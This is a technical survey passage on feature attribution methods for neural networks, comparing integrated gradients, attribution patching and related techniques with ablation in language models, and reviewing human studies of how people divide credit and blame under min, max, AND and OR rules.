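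The evidence for Guided IG is less consistent. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared it with integrated gradients on six networks with three tests, and Guided IG did worse in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Both this study and Walker and colleagues' tested a ResNet-101 by restoring pixels to a blurred image and tracking how often the network classified it correctly. Guided IG scored higher than integrated gradients in Walker and colleagues' study (0.626 versus 0.571) but lower in the 2026 study (0.550 versus 0.684).

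The two studies took their trained networks from different software libraries and used different numbers of points for integrated gradients, 50 in the earlier study and 200 in the later one. Using only 50 points could have put integrated gradients at a disadvantage in the earlier study, where better sampling alone improved its score.

In Zhuo and Ge's results, the effect of the path is hard to separate from that of the baseline. They removed pixels in order of credit and measured the remaining class score, so lower is better. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 0.205, Guided IG 0.212 and their own method 0.115. But expected gradients, which uses other images as baselines and straight paths, scored 0.116, so a better baseline seems to be enough to get nearly the same improvement on this test. Their path did help when they added pixels instead, a test where higher is better. Their method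 scored 0.656 and expected gradients 0.557.

The treatment of negative credits can change which method scores higher. Murphy and Shrestha compared integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, using a ResNet-50 and 1,000 photographs. When they ranked pixels by the absolute value of their credits, SmoothGrad scored 0.165 and integrated gradients 0.080. When they counted only positive credits, SmoothGrad scored 0.020 and integrated gradients 0.076.

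Agreement with human expectations is an unreliable substitute for these tests. Sundararajan and colleagues found in 2016 that for 82 of 100 photographs, integrated gradients placed more of its credit inside a hand-drawn box around the object than the gradient did. But in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), the method whose credits overlapped most with the objects was worse than several others at finding pixels whose removal lowered the output.

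### Why removing the flat part doesn't help with the minimum

The output of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ never flattens on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, because its slope with respect to the smaller input, $x_1$, is always 1. Split IG cuts the line at 0.9 and gives credits of $(0.9, 0)$. Integrated Decision Gradients multiplies every slope by the same rate of 1 and gives $(1, 0)$. Path-sampled integrated gradients, with evenly spread baselines, gives $(0.5, 0)$. Reweighting the points cannot give $x_2$ any credit, because the slope with respect to $x_2$ is zero at all of them.

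Guided IG doesn't follow the straight line from the baseline to the input. But for min, its simplest form first moves whichever input is currently larger, because that input's slope is zero, and the last input to move still gets all the credit.

Myana and colleagues' method gives both inputs credit. At each point on the line, it divides the change in output among the inputs in proportion to $e^{g_i^2/\tau}$, where $g_i$ is the slope in input $i$ and $\tau$ is a constant they usually set to 3. These shares are always positive, so a flat stretch cannot produce large credits that cancel. For the min function at $(1, 3)$, the slopes of 1 and 0 give credits of about $(0.58, 0.42)$.

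But the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, gets the same credits. On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, it has the same outputs and slopes as the minimum. A method that uses only these outputs and slopes must give both functions the same credits, so if it credits $x_2$, the larger input, for the minimum, it must also credit $x_2$ for $f$, where $x_2$ has no effect.

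## Gradient scores compared with ablation inside networks

A researcher can replace a component inside a network and measure how the output changes, whereas nobody can look up the correct credit for a pixel. Researchers often replace components to find which parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour. One method, activation patching, is a kind of ablation that takes its baseline values from another prompt. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as one that asks for Barcelona's country and one that asks for Beijing's, then repeats the first run with one component's activation (the number or numbers it outputs) copied from the second. If the model becomes much less confident of "Spain", the component matters for that answer.

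Every replacement takes another run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attribution patching needs only two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation to estimate the effects of all these replacements. It multiplies the slope at a component by the change in the component's activation:

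$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation in the original run, $a'$ is its replacement, $F$ is the output, and the slope is taken at $a$. If $a'$ is 0, the result is gradient times input with the sign reversed. This result predicts how much $F$ will change when $a$ is replaced, so an experiment can show whether it is right or wrong.

### Replacing and restoring the inputs of a gate

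Suppose part of a network computes the minimum of two internal components with activations 1 and 3. The gradient for the larger one is 0, so attribution patching predicts that replacing its activation with 0 would leave the minimum unchanged, when it would actually fall from 1 to 0. Whether the larger component deserves zero credit is debatable, but the prediction is wrong, and a researcher who relied on it would miss a component that affects the output.

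For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, each input's slope again matches the effect of ablating that input alone. Integrated gradients splits the output equally between the two inputs, so each score is only half the effect of ablating that input.

For the OR $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, both slopes are 0, which also correctly predicts the effect of ablating one input, since setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. But a researcher who tested only one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

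She could find both by starting from the other prompt. Noising replaces a component in a working run to test whether the behaviour needs it. Denoising restores a component in a broken run to test whether that is enough to bring the behaviour back. The table compares the actual changes with the gradient estimates, using $(0, 0)$ as the broken run.

| Function and working values | Fall when one is replaced | Estimated fall | Rise when one is restored | Estimated rise |
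|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | undefined |
| $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | undefined |
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| $x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The two undefined entries are ties, where the slope depends on the software.

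*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses this difference to sort the connections in a circuit. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to gates that add. If the two searches aren't equally strict, some adding connections end up in the wrong group. In the language models studied, OR gates typically join backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often join routes for different functions that are all necessary.

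The paper also states that gradient estimates in a working run recover every input of an AND gate. This is true of the product, but the first row of the table is a counterexample. For OR gates, the paper finds that these estimates recover no inputs, while a search that removes connections one after another recovers some. Once the search removes one input of an OR, the output depends on the other, so the search keeps it.

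Even a product can cause errors further back in the network. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a component with activation $X = 3$ that feeds both factors of a product, as $4X$ and $5X$. The output is $12 \cdot 15 = 180$, and replacing $X$ with 0 lowers it by 180. The slope in $X$ is 120, so attribution patching predicts a fall of $120 \cdot 3 = 360$. This is twice the true fall because it adds the effects of removing each factor while the other keeps its original value.

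### Two problems with attention

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in a prompt. Each position has a score and a value. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A language model has many units, called attention heads, that each do this.

Suppose three positions have scores $(4, 4, 0)$ and values $(1, 1, 0)$. The weights are in proportion to $e^4$, $e^4$ and $1$, which makes them about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the output is 0.991. With $s_k$ for the weights and $v_k$ for the values, the slope of the output in the first score is

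$$s_1 \big[ s_2 (v_1 - v_2) + s_3 (v_1 - v_3) \big] = 0.495 \cdot 0.009 \approx 0.0045$$

The second position contributes nothing to the gradient of the first score because the two positions have equal values. Raising the first score takes weight mostly from the second position, and moving weight between equal values doesn't change the output.

Removing the first position from the softmax lowers the output by only about 0.009, because the second position's weight rises to 0.982. Removing both lowers it by the entire 0.991, more than 50 times the sum of the two separate drops. The two positions therefore act like the inputs of an OR. The gradient misses them because each one's separate effect really is small.

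Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They prove that the slopes become small whenever the positions with substantial weights contribute equally to the output. To look for it in language models, they took the top 1 percent of attention weights by importance and kept the cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 such cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. Ablating the two largest scores together in these cases consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. The counts show that self-repair is widespread, but they don't measure what share of all attention it affects, because the cases were selected to meet the conditions under which the theory predicts it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that models also compensate for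 the loss of whole attention heads, partly because later normalisation steps amplify whatever remains.

Kramár and colleagues describe a different problem, in which attribution patching misestimates the effect of even a single replacement. Suppose two positions have scores $(6, 0)$ and values $(1, 0)$, so the output is 0.998. If the other prompt changes the first score to $-2$, the output falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. The slope at the original score is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.02. The softmax is saturated at the original score, but the replacement moves the score well outside the flat region.

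They recalculate the softmax with the new scores and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This gives the correct answer of 0.878 here. In the example with three positions, it also correctly gives 0.009 for removing the first, but a researcher looking for important positions would still overlook both.

### What attribution patching misses in language models

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with actual replacements in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked much too low were queries and keys, the activations that determine attention scores. Replacing many of these substantially changed the attention weights, as expected if saturation was the cause. Recalculating the softmax greatly reduced the number of misses.

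The researchers propose using the estimates only to decide which components to replace first. Replacing a component exposes any overestimate of its effect, but a component with an estimate near zero may never be tested. Even so, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any of the alternatives they tried. When they required it to find only 90 percent of the important components, few of the remaining misses mattered.

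Cancellation can also cause misses. In the minimum $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3, 1)$, the two slopes of $x_1$ cancel, so its gradient score is zero. Replacing $x_1$ with 0 lowers the output by 3 directly and raises it by 2 through the ReLU, a net drop of 1. The gradient estimate of the second effect is 3 instead of 2 because it extends the slope past the point where the ReLU's output reaches zero.

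To reduce such misses, Kramár and colleagues repeat the gradient calculation once for each layer, blocking that layer's contribution each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the ReLU gives $x_1$ a slope of 1, so the component is no longer missed. Of the three worst neuron misses that this corrected in Pythia-12B, two involved neurons whose direct effects were more than 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its miss must have had another cause. Cancellation also tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces the problem.

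Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error of attribution patching was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects.

They trace most of the error to curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes as the activation moves towards its replacement. For a component with a single activation that changes by $\delta$,

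$$\text{effect} \approx \delta F'(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 F''(a)$$

Attribution patching uses only the first term, so it ignores curvature, which comes mainly from the rest of the network rather than from the component itself. When Zhang and Wang corrected only for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, the estimates got worse. They therefore calculate the second term for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass. They can also divide the replacement into several steps and apply the correction at each step.

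On a task where GPT-2 must work out which of two people receives something, the correction reduced the error from 18 to 12 percent, and five steps reduced it to 3 percent. One attention head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it to 12th. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 percent, while five steps reduced it from 22 to 18 percent.

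An exact minimum is a hard case for this approach. At $(1, 3)$, the slope and the curvature for the larger component are both zero, so a single correction leaves the estimate at 0. With five steps from 3 down to 0, the slope is 1 only at the start of the last step, where the activation is 0.6, so the estimated fall is 0.6 instead of 1. More steps would improve the estimate. The theory assumes that curvature changes gradually, which is reasonable for the smooth functions in many language models but not for the kink in a minimum.

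Zhang and Wang also tested integrated gradients on a path where only one head changes. By completeness, the exact integral on such a path must equal the effect of replacing that head. As the larger component of the minimum falls from 3 to 0, the slope is 0 until the component reaches 1, and 1 after that, so the integral gives the correct fall of 1. This version therefore estimates an effect rather than sharing credit, but it needs separate gradient calculations for every head. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 days of GPU time per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

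With ten points on the path, integrated gradients reduced the error on GPT-2's task to 3 percent. But on a factual task in Pythia-410M, the error was still 64 percent, compared with 69 percent for attribution patching. This is surprising because the method approximates an exact formula. Either the slopes change sharply over short stretches that ten points miss, or the two measurements differ for some reason other than curvature.

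A newer approach performs some real replacements. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) starts from the observation that the errors of attribution patching follow patterns. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the error. Errors on a single prompt also tended to have the same sign, and each component tended to have similar errors on different prompts.

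Their method replaces a small sample of components, including some with low estimates, and shifts all the untested estimates by the median error in the sample. It uses the remaining replacements on the components with the largest estimates. For the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent on three tasks, compared with using the same computation only to check the largest estimates. A common shift cannot identify one missed input of a minimum. Errors on earlier prompts are more useful for finding such an input because they show which components the gradient regularly gets wrong. On a factual task, corrections learned from these errors reduced the error in the components' average effects by 75 to 79 percent.

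### Replacing many components together

Most researchers use these scores to find a circuit, which they test by replacing everything outside it at once. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task after this replacement. They score edges, the connections between components, and compare ordinary attribution patching with a version based on integrated gradients. This version blends the two prompts' inputs in five steps and averages the gradients, so all the components change together.

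The main reason for blending is saturation, which is extreme when the output measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common choice. This divergence is how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. In the original run it is zero, its minimum, so all the slopes are zero and attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero. At the blended inputs, the slopes are no longer zero.

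If blending moves both components in proportion from 0 to their working values, the scores have the same magnitudes as those from integrated gradients. Blending therefore credits both inputs of a saturated OR, which replacing one component at a time in a working run cannot do, but it still gives no credit to the larger input of a minimum.

Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. For each method, they built circuits of increasing size, mostly up to 1,000 edges. Circuits from the blended version were at least as faithful as those from ordinary attribution patching, and more faithful on many tasks. Both kinds overlapped heavily with reference circuits built from actual replacements despite these differences in faithfulness, so a high overlap did not guarantee that a circuit worked. Circuits that used the exact effect of replacing each edge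 were sometimes more faithful than either.

The exact effects come from replacing one edge at a time, but the test replaces thousands, so they are an imperfect guide. Edin and colleagues therefore changed the gradient to estimate joint effects. Their method, GIM, calculates the slopes of attention as if the weights were more evenly spread. For scores of $(4, 4, 0)$, its usual setting changes the weights it uses to about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. This raises $s_1 s_3$, the product that determined the slope, from 0.0045 to about 0.030. GIM also treats the scaling factor in normalisation steps as a constant and halves the gradient at products, which corrects the estimate of 360 to 180.

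The table shows results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for the three settings where exact single-edge replacements were also available. The score measures how well circuits of different sizes perform the task, and higher is better.

| Method | GPT-2, who receives something | Qwen-2.5, who receives something | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replacement of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
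| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching with blended inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

On Qwen-2.5, both the blended version and GIM did better than the exact effects that attribution patching estimates, but the measure used here favours circuits that leave out components working against the right answer. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the signs of the scores when choosing edges, GIM did only about as well as the blended version.

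It is also unclear how much of GIM's advantage comes from its treatment of attention. Edin and colleagues tested this on attributions to words by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring the effect on the model's answer. For a small Llama model on a set of yes/no questions, the full method scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 without the change to attention and 0.36 without the change to normalisation. The pattern was similar for most other models and datasets.

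Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores with the effects of single replacements and found GIM significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. They don't consider this a failure, since GIM is meant for finding circuits. A method that gives both inputs of an OR a high score must be wrong about the effect of removing only one of them.

The most complete comparison with single replacements comes from a much smaller network. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studies a model of the fruit fly's visual system that estimates motion and has 604 types of connection, few enough to ablate every one. Dhawan ablated each type in ten trained copies of the model, for two behaviours, and compared the effects with the scores from attribution patching and from a version of integrated gradients that scales all the connections together.

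When ablation set a connection to zero, the rank correlation between attribution patching scores and the true effects was 0.90 for one behaviour and 0.89 for the other. For integrated gradients it was 0.78 and 0.61, so averaging the slopes made the predictions worse, as it does for the product.

The replacement value mattered even more than the choice of method. Dhawan also replaced each connection's signal with its average over other films. Attribution patching estimates calculated for this replacement correlated with the measured effects at 0.88 and 0.86. Estimates calculated for zero ablation correlated with the same effects at only 0.19 and 0.06. They still ranked most of the important connections highly, but their sizes were a poor guide to the effects of replacing signals with averages.

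Even the matched estimates missed many of the most important connections. Listing the 20 most important connections for each of the two behaviours in each of the ten models gives 400 entries. Attribution patching left 72 of these out of its own top 40, and integrated gradients left out 127. Inhibitory connections were about as common among the misses as among the important connections in general, so inhibition doesn't explain the misses.

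Dhawan then kept only the highest-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the model still reproduced its responses to at least six of eight short films. Integrated gradients did better on this test, although attribution patching had predicted the true single-connection effects more accurately. The median number of connections needed was 320 with the ranking from integrated gradients, the same as with the ranking from the true effects, and all 604 with the ranking from attribution patching.

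## How people divide credit under min and max rules

Running a network cannot settle whether the larger input of a minimum deserves credit. If the choice is subjective, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggested, people's choices are evidence of which answer readers will expect. Psychologists and computer scientists have asked people to divide credit or blame when a result depended on the best contribution, the worst contribution or two causes together.

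### Dividing a prize

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, ran two tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They compared their own method, SHAP, which the paper introduced, with DeepLIFT and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around an input. They assumed that a good explanation of a simple model should match the explanations of people who understand that model.

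In the first test, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Thirty people divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the second, 52 people read a story about three men who were paid according to the highest score among them. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earned 5 dollars, which the participants divided among them.

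The table shows the answers of three attribution methods, using a baseline of zeros.

| Test | Shapley value | Integrated gradients | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness score of 2, both symptoms present | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (-3, -3) |
| Profit of 5 dollars, scores of 5, 4 and 0 | (3, 2, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

Lundberg and Lee report only the most common answer in each test. They found that these answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with DeepLIFT or LIME. One of the paper's reviewers described the match with SHAP as perfect. If so, the most common answers were $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 2, 0)$.

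The two symptoms in the sickness score have equal values and interchangeable roles, so any complete method that respects symmetry gives $(1, 1)$. The score therefore can't help us choose between the Shapley value and integrated gradients. The two methods give different answers for the prize, where the participants' answer counts against giving all the credit to the critical input.

The credits people give for the maximum also imply credits for the minimum, if the two sets must add up to the credits for the sum. The natural credits for the sum of the first two scores are 5 and 4, so someone who gives $(3, 2)$ for the maximum must give $(2, 2)$ for the minimum, which is its Shapley value. But Lundberg and Lee didn't ask about a minimum, and people's intuitions may not add up in this way.

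The most common answer among the 52 participants may have come from fewer than half of them. They were dividing money, so they may have considered what was fair to the second man, who would have earned 4 dollars alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conceded that an axiom about sharing costs was less convincing for networks, and the same doubt applies to intuitions about sharing prizes.

The choice of examples also matters. In the reviews that the NIPS conference published with the paper (2017), the same reviewer objected that Lundberg and Lee had picked cases that favoured SHAP. The counterexample was a ReLU unit with a negative bias that detects a pattern in an image. When the unit outputs zero, a person might give every pixel zero credit because the image as a whole doesn't match, while SHAP might give positive credit to the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative credit to the rest. The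 reviewer later wrote that Lundberg and Lee had addressed these concerns.

### Two symptoms that count only together

The same research group ran two further studies with logical rules. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 people a small decision tree that computed an AND, giving a high risk of disease only to someone with both a fever and a cough. The participants learned that having both symptoms had raised a person's risk from an average of 20 to 80, and they divided the 60-point increase between the symptoms.

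The most common answer was an equal split. A smaller group gave more credit to fever, which the tree checks first, and a still smaller group gave more to cough. The Saabas method, which follows the tree's order, also gives more to cough. If each symptom is present in half the population, independently of the other, learning that a patient has a fever raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and learning that they also have a cough raises it to 80. The Saabas method therefore gives fever 20 and cough 40. The Shapley value averages these credits with those from the reverse order, which gives each symptom 30.

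*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a larger set of cases. Thirty-three people divided the blame for a sickness score among fever, cough and headache, under rules labelled AND, OR, XOR and SUM. Headache never affected the score. They did this for three patients under each rule: one with only a headache, one with a headache and a cough, and one with all three symptoms. The most popular division matched the Shapley value in all twelve cases, while the Saabas method differed from it in several.

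None of the twelve cases distinguishes the Shapley value from other complete methods that satisfy symmetry and the dummy axiom, so this record is less impressive than it looks. Compared with a healthy person, the first patient has no relevant symptom, the second has one, and the third has two that are equal and interchangeable. The study is evidence against following the order of a tree, but it provides little evidence about how people divide credit for a minimum of two unequal inputs.

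### Responsibility that need not add up

Dividing money or points forces the shares to add up to a total. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a measure without this restriction. An input is decisive if changing it alone would change the outcome. If it isn't decisive, we count the fewest other inputs that would have to change first to make it so, without changing the outcome themselves. With $N$ for that number,

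$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{N + 1}$$

An input that no such changes could make decisive has a responsibility of 0.

When both inputs of an AND are on, switching off either one makes the output false, so $N$ is 0 and each input has a responsibility of 1. When both inputs of an OR are on, switching off one changes the output only if the other is already off, so $N$ is 1 and each input has a responsibility of 1/2.

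Chockler and Halpern use elections as their main example. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of her six voters is decisive. If she wins 11–0, five other voters must change sides before any one vote is decisive. The table compares the measure with the Shapley value, counting a true output or a win as 1 and starting from a baseline with no votes for her.

| Outcome | Responsibility of each | Total | Shapley value of each |
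|---|---|---|---|
| AND, both inputs on | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| OR, both inputs on | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Election won 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Election won 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |

Unlike the Shapley value, the measure distinguishes AND from OR. It matches ablation for AND, but it credits at least one input for OR, whereas ablation gives both inputs zero credit.

The measure also fits the division of the prize if we apply it to each dollar separately. Either of the first two men could have earned each of the first four dollars, so each man has a responsibility of 1/2 for each of those dollars. Only the first man could have earned the fifth, so he has a responsibility of 1 for it. The totals are $(3, 2, 0)$. But for the minimum at $(1, 3)$, the same calculation gives $(1, 1)$, because every part of the output requires both inputs.

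Responsibility can depend on how we model the events. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would shatter it. A model that contains only the throws and the shattering is an OR, so each throw has a responsibility of 1/2. If the model also includes that Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's responsibility is 0 and Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on which hypothetical changes we allow. The bottle shatters after the same combinations of throws in both models, so the measure, like DeepLIFT, depends on the steps between the inputs and the outcome.

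### Blame in teams

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) tested this measure on 69 people. Each participant played ten rounds of a game with three computer players. In each round, everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a diagram. The participant then saw all four answers and rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three scoring rules. Under the sum rule, the team lost if its errors totalled more than 6. Under the "least" rule, it lost if its least accurate player was off by more than 2, so all four players had to be within 2 for the team to win. Under the "most" rule, it won if at least one player was exactly right. The last two rules take the min and max of the players' accuracy, then apply a threshold to decide whether the team wins.

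Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared three models of the ratings. The matching model rates players by their own accuracy. The counterfactual model gives 10 to anyone who could have changed the result on their own and 0 to everyone else. The structural model multiplies Chockler and Halpern's measure by 10. The table shows the three predictions for a loss under the "least" rule. It also shows the credits that integrated gradients and the Shapley value would give for the team's error, which is the largest of the four errors.

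| Player | Error | Matching | Counterfactual | Structural | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2.08 |
| Kathy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mark | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Toby | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.08 |

John and Toby were both off by more than 2, so neither could have saved the team alone, and the counterfactual model blames nobody.

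The structural model fitted the ratings best. Its median correlation with a participant's ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the counterfactual model and 0.42 for the matching model. It fitted best for 52 participants, and the matching model fitted best for the other 17. People therefore took the scoring rule into account, and they held players responsible even when no single player could have changed the result.

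The structural model assigns equal blame to John and Toby, but in lost rounds participants gave more blame to players with larger errors under all three rules. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also weigh the size of each error. Their results count against a purely counterfactual account of blame. However, they tested neither the Shapley value nor a model that assigns blame only to the worst player, as integrated gradients would here, so the study does not directly compare the two answers in dispute.

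Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) conclude from this research in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* that people don't simply divide a fixed amount of responsibility. Several people can each be fully responsible for one outcome, just as a court doesn't shorten a murder sentence because there were more murderers. This suggests that the form of the question affects the answer. Someone asked to divide the credit for one bicycle between frames and wheels may choose equal halves, but could give both a 10 if asked to rate each on a separate scale from 0 to 10.

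Lagnado and colleagues also add a second factor, criticality, to the model. The first factor, pivotality, is whether a person made a difference to the outcome, as in Chockler and Halpern's measure. Criticality is how important the person seemed for the outcome before anyone acted. They report that a new experiment varying both factors supports the combined model. A single score for an input either mixes the two factors or leaves one out.

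People also consider how contributions combine when they assign blame. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three experiments in which people blamed a team member more if her complement succeeded than if her substitute did. A complement is a teammate whose success counts only together with hers, as in an AND, and a substitute is one whose success can replace hers, as in an OR.

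### From intuition to understanding a network

These studies show what people mean by credit when they already know the rule. They cannot show whether an attribution describes a network correctly, which depends on what the network computes, not on what the reader expects. Unlike the participants, someone reading an attribution for a real network starts with the scores and has to work out the rule.

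Scores that match people's intuitions don't necessarily help them either. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) compared SHAP values with contributions that people had assigned. In most cases the model was right and the two sets of scores had a correlation above 0.20, which the paper describes as strong agreement. Yet showing people the SHAP values had no significant effect on how well they did the task. A useful effect remains possible, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about half the odds of success to 2.6 times the odds.

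*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) describes a more direct test, in which people used SHAP or LIME explanations to work out what a model would predict. On one question, 15 of the 22 people with SHAP explanations identified the correct label but failed to predict the model's behaviour. They could have found the label from their own knowledge of the task, but they needed to understand the model to predict its answer.
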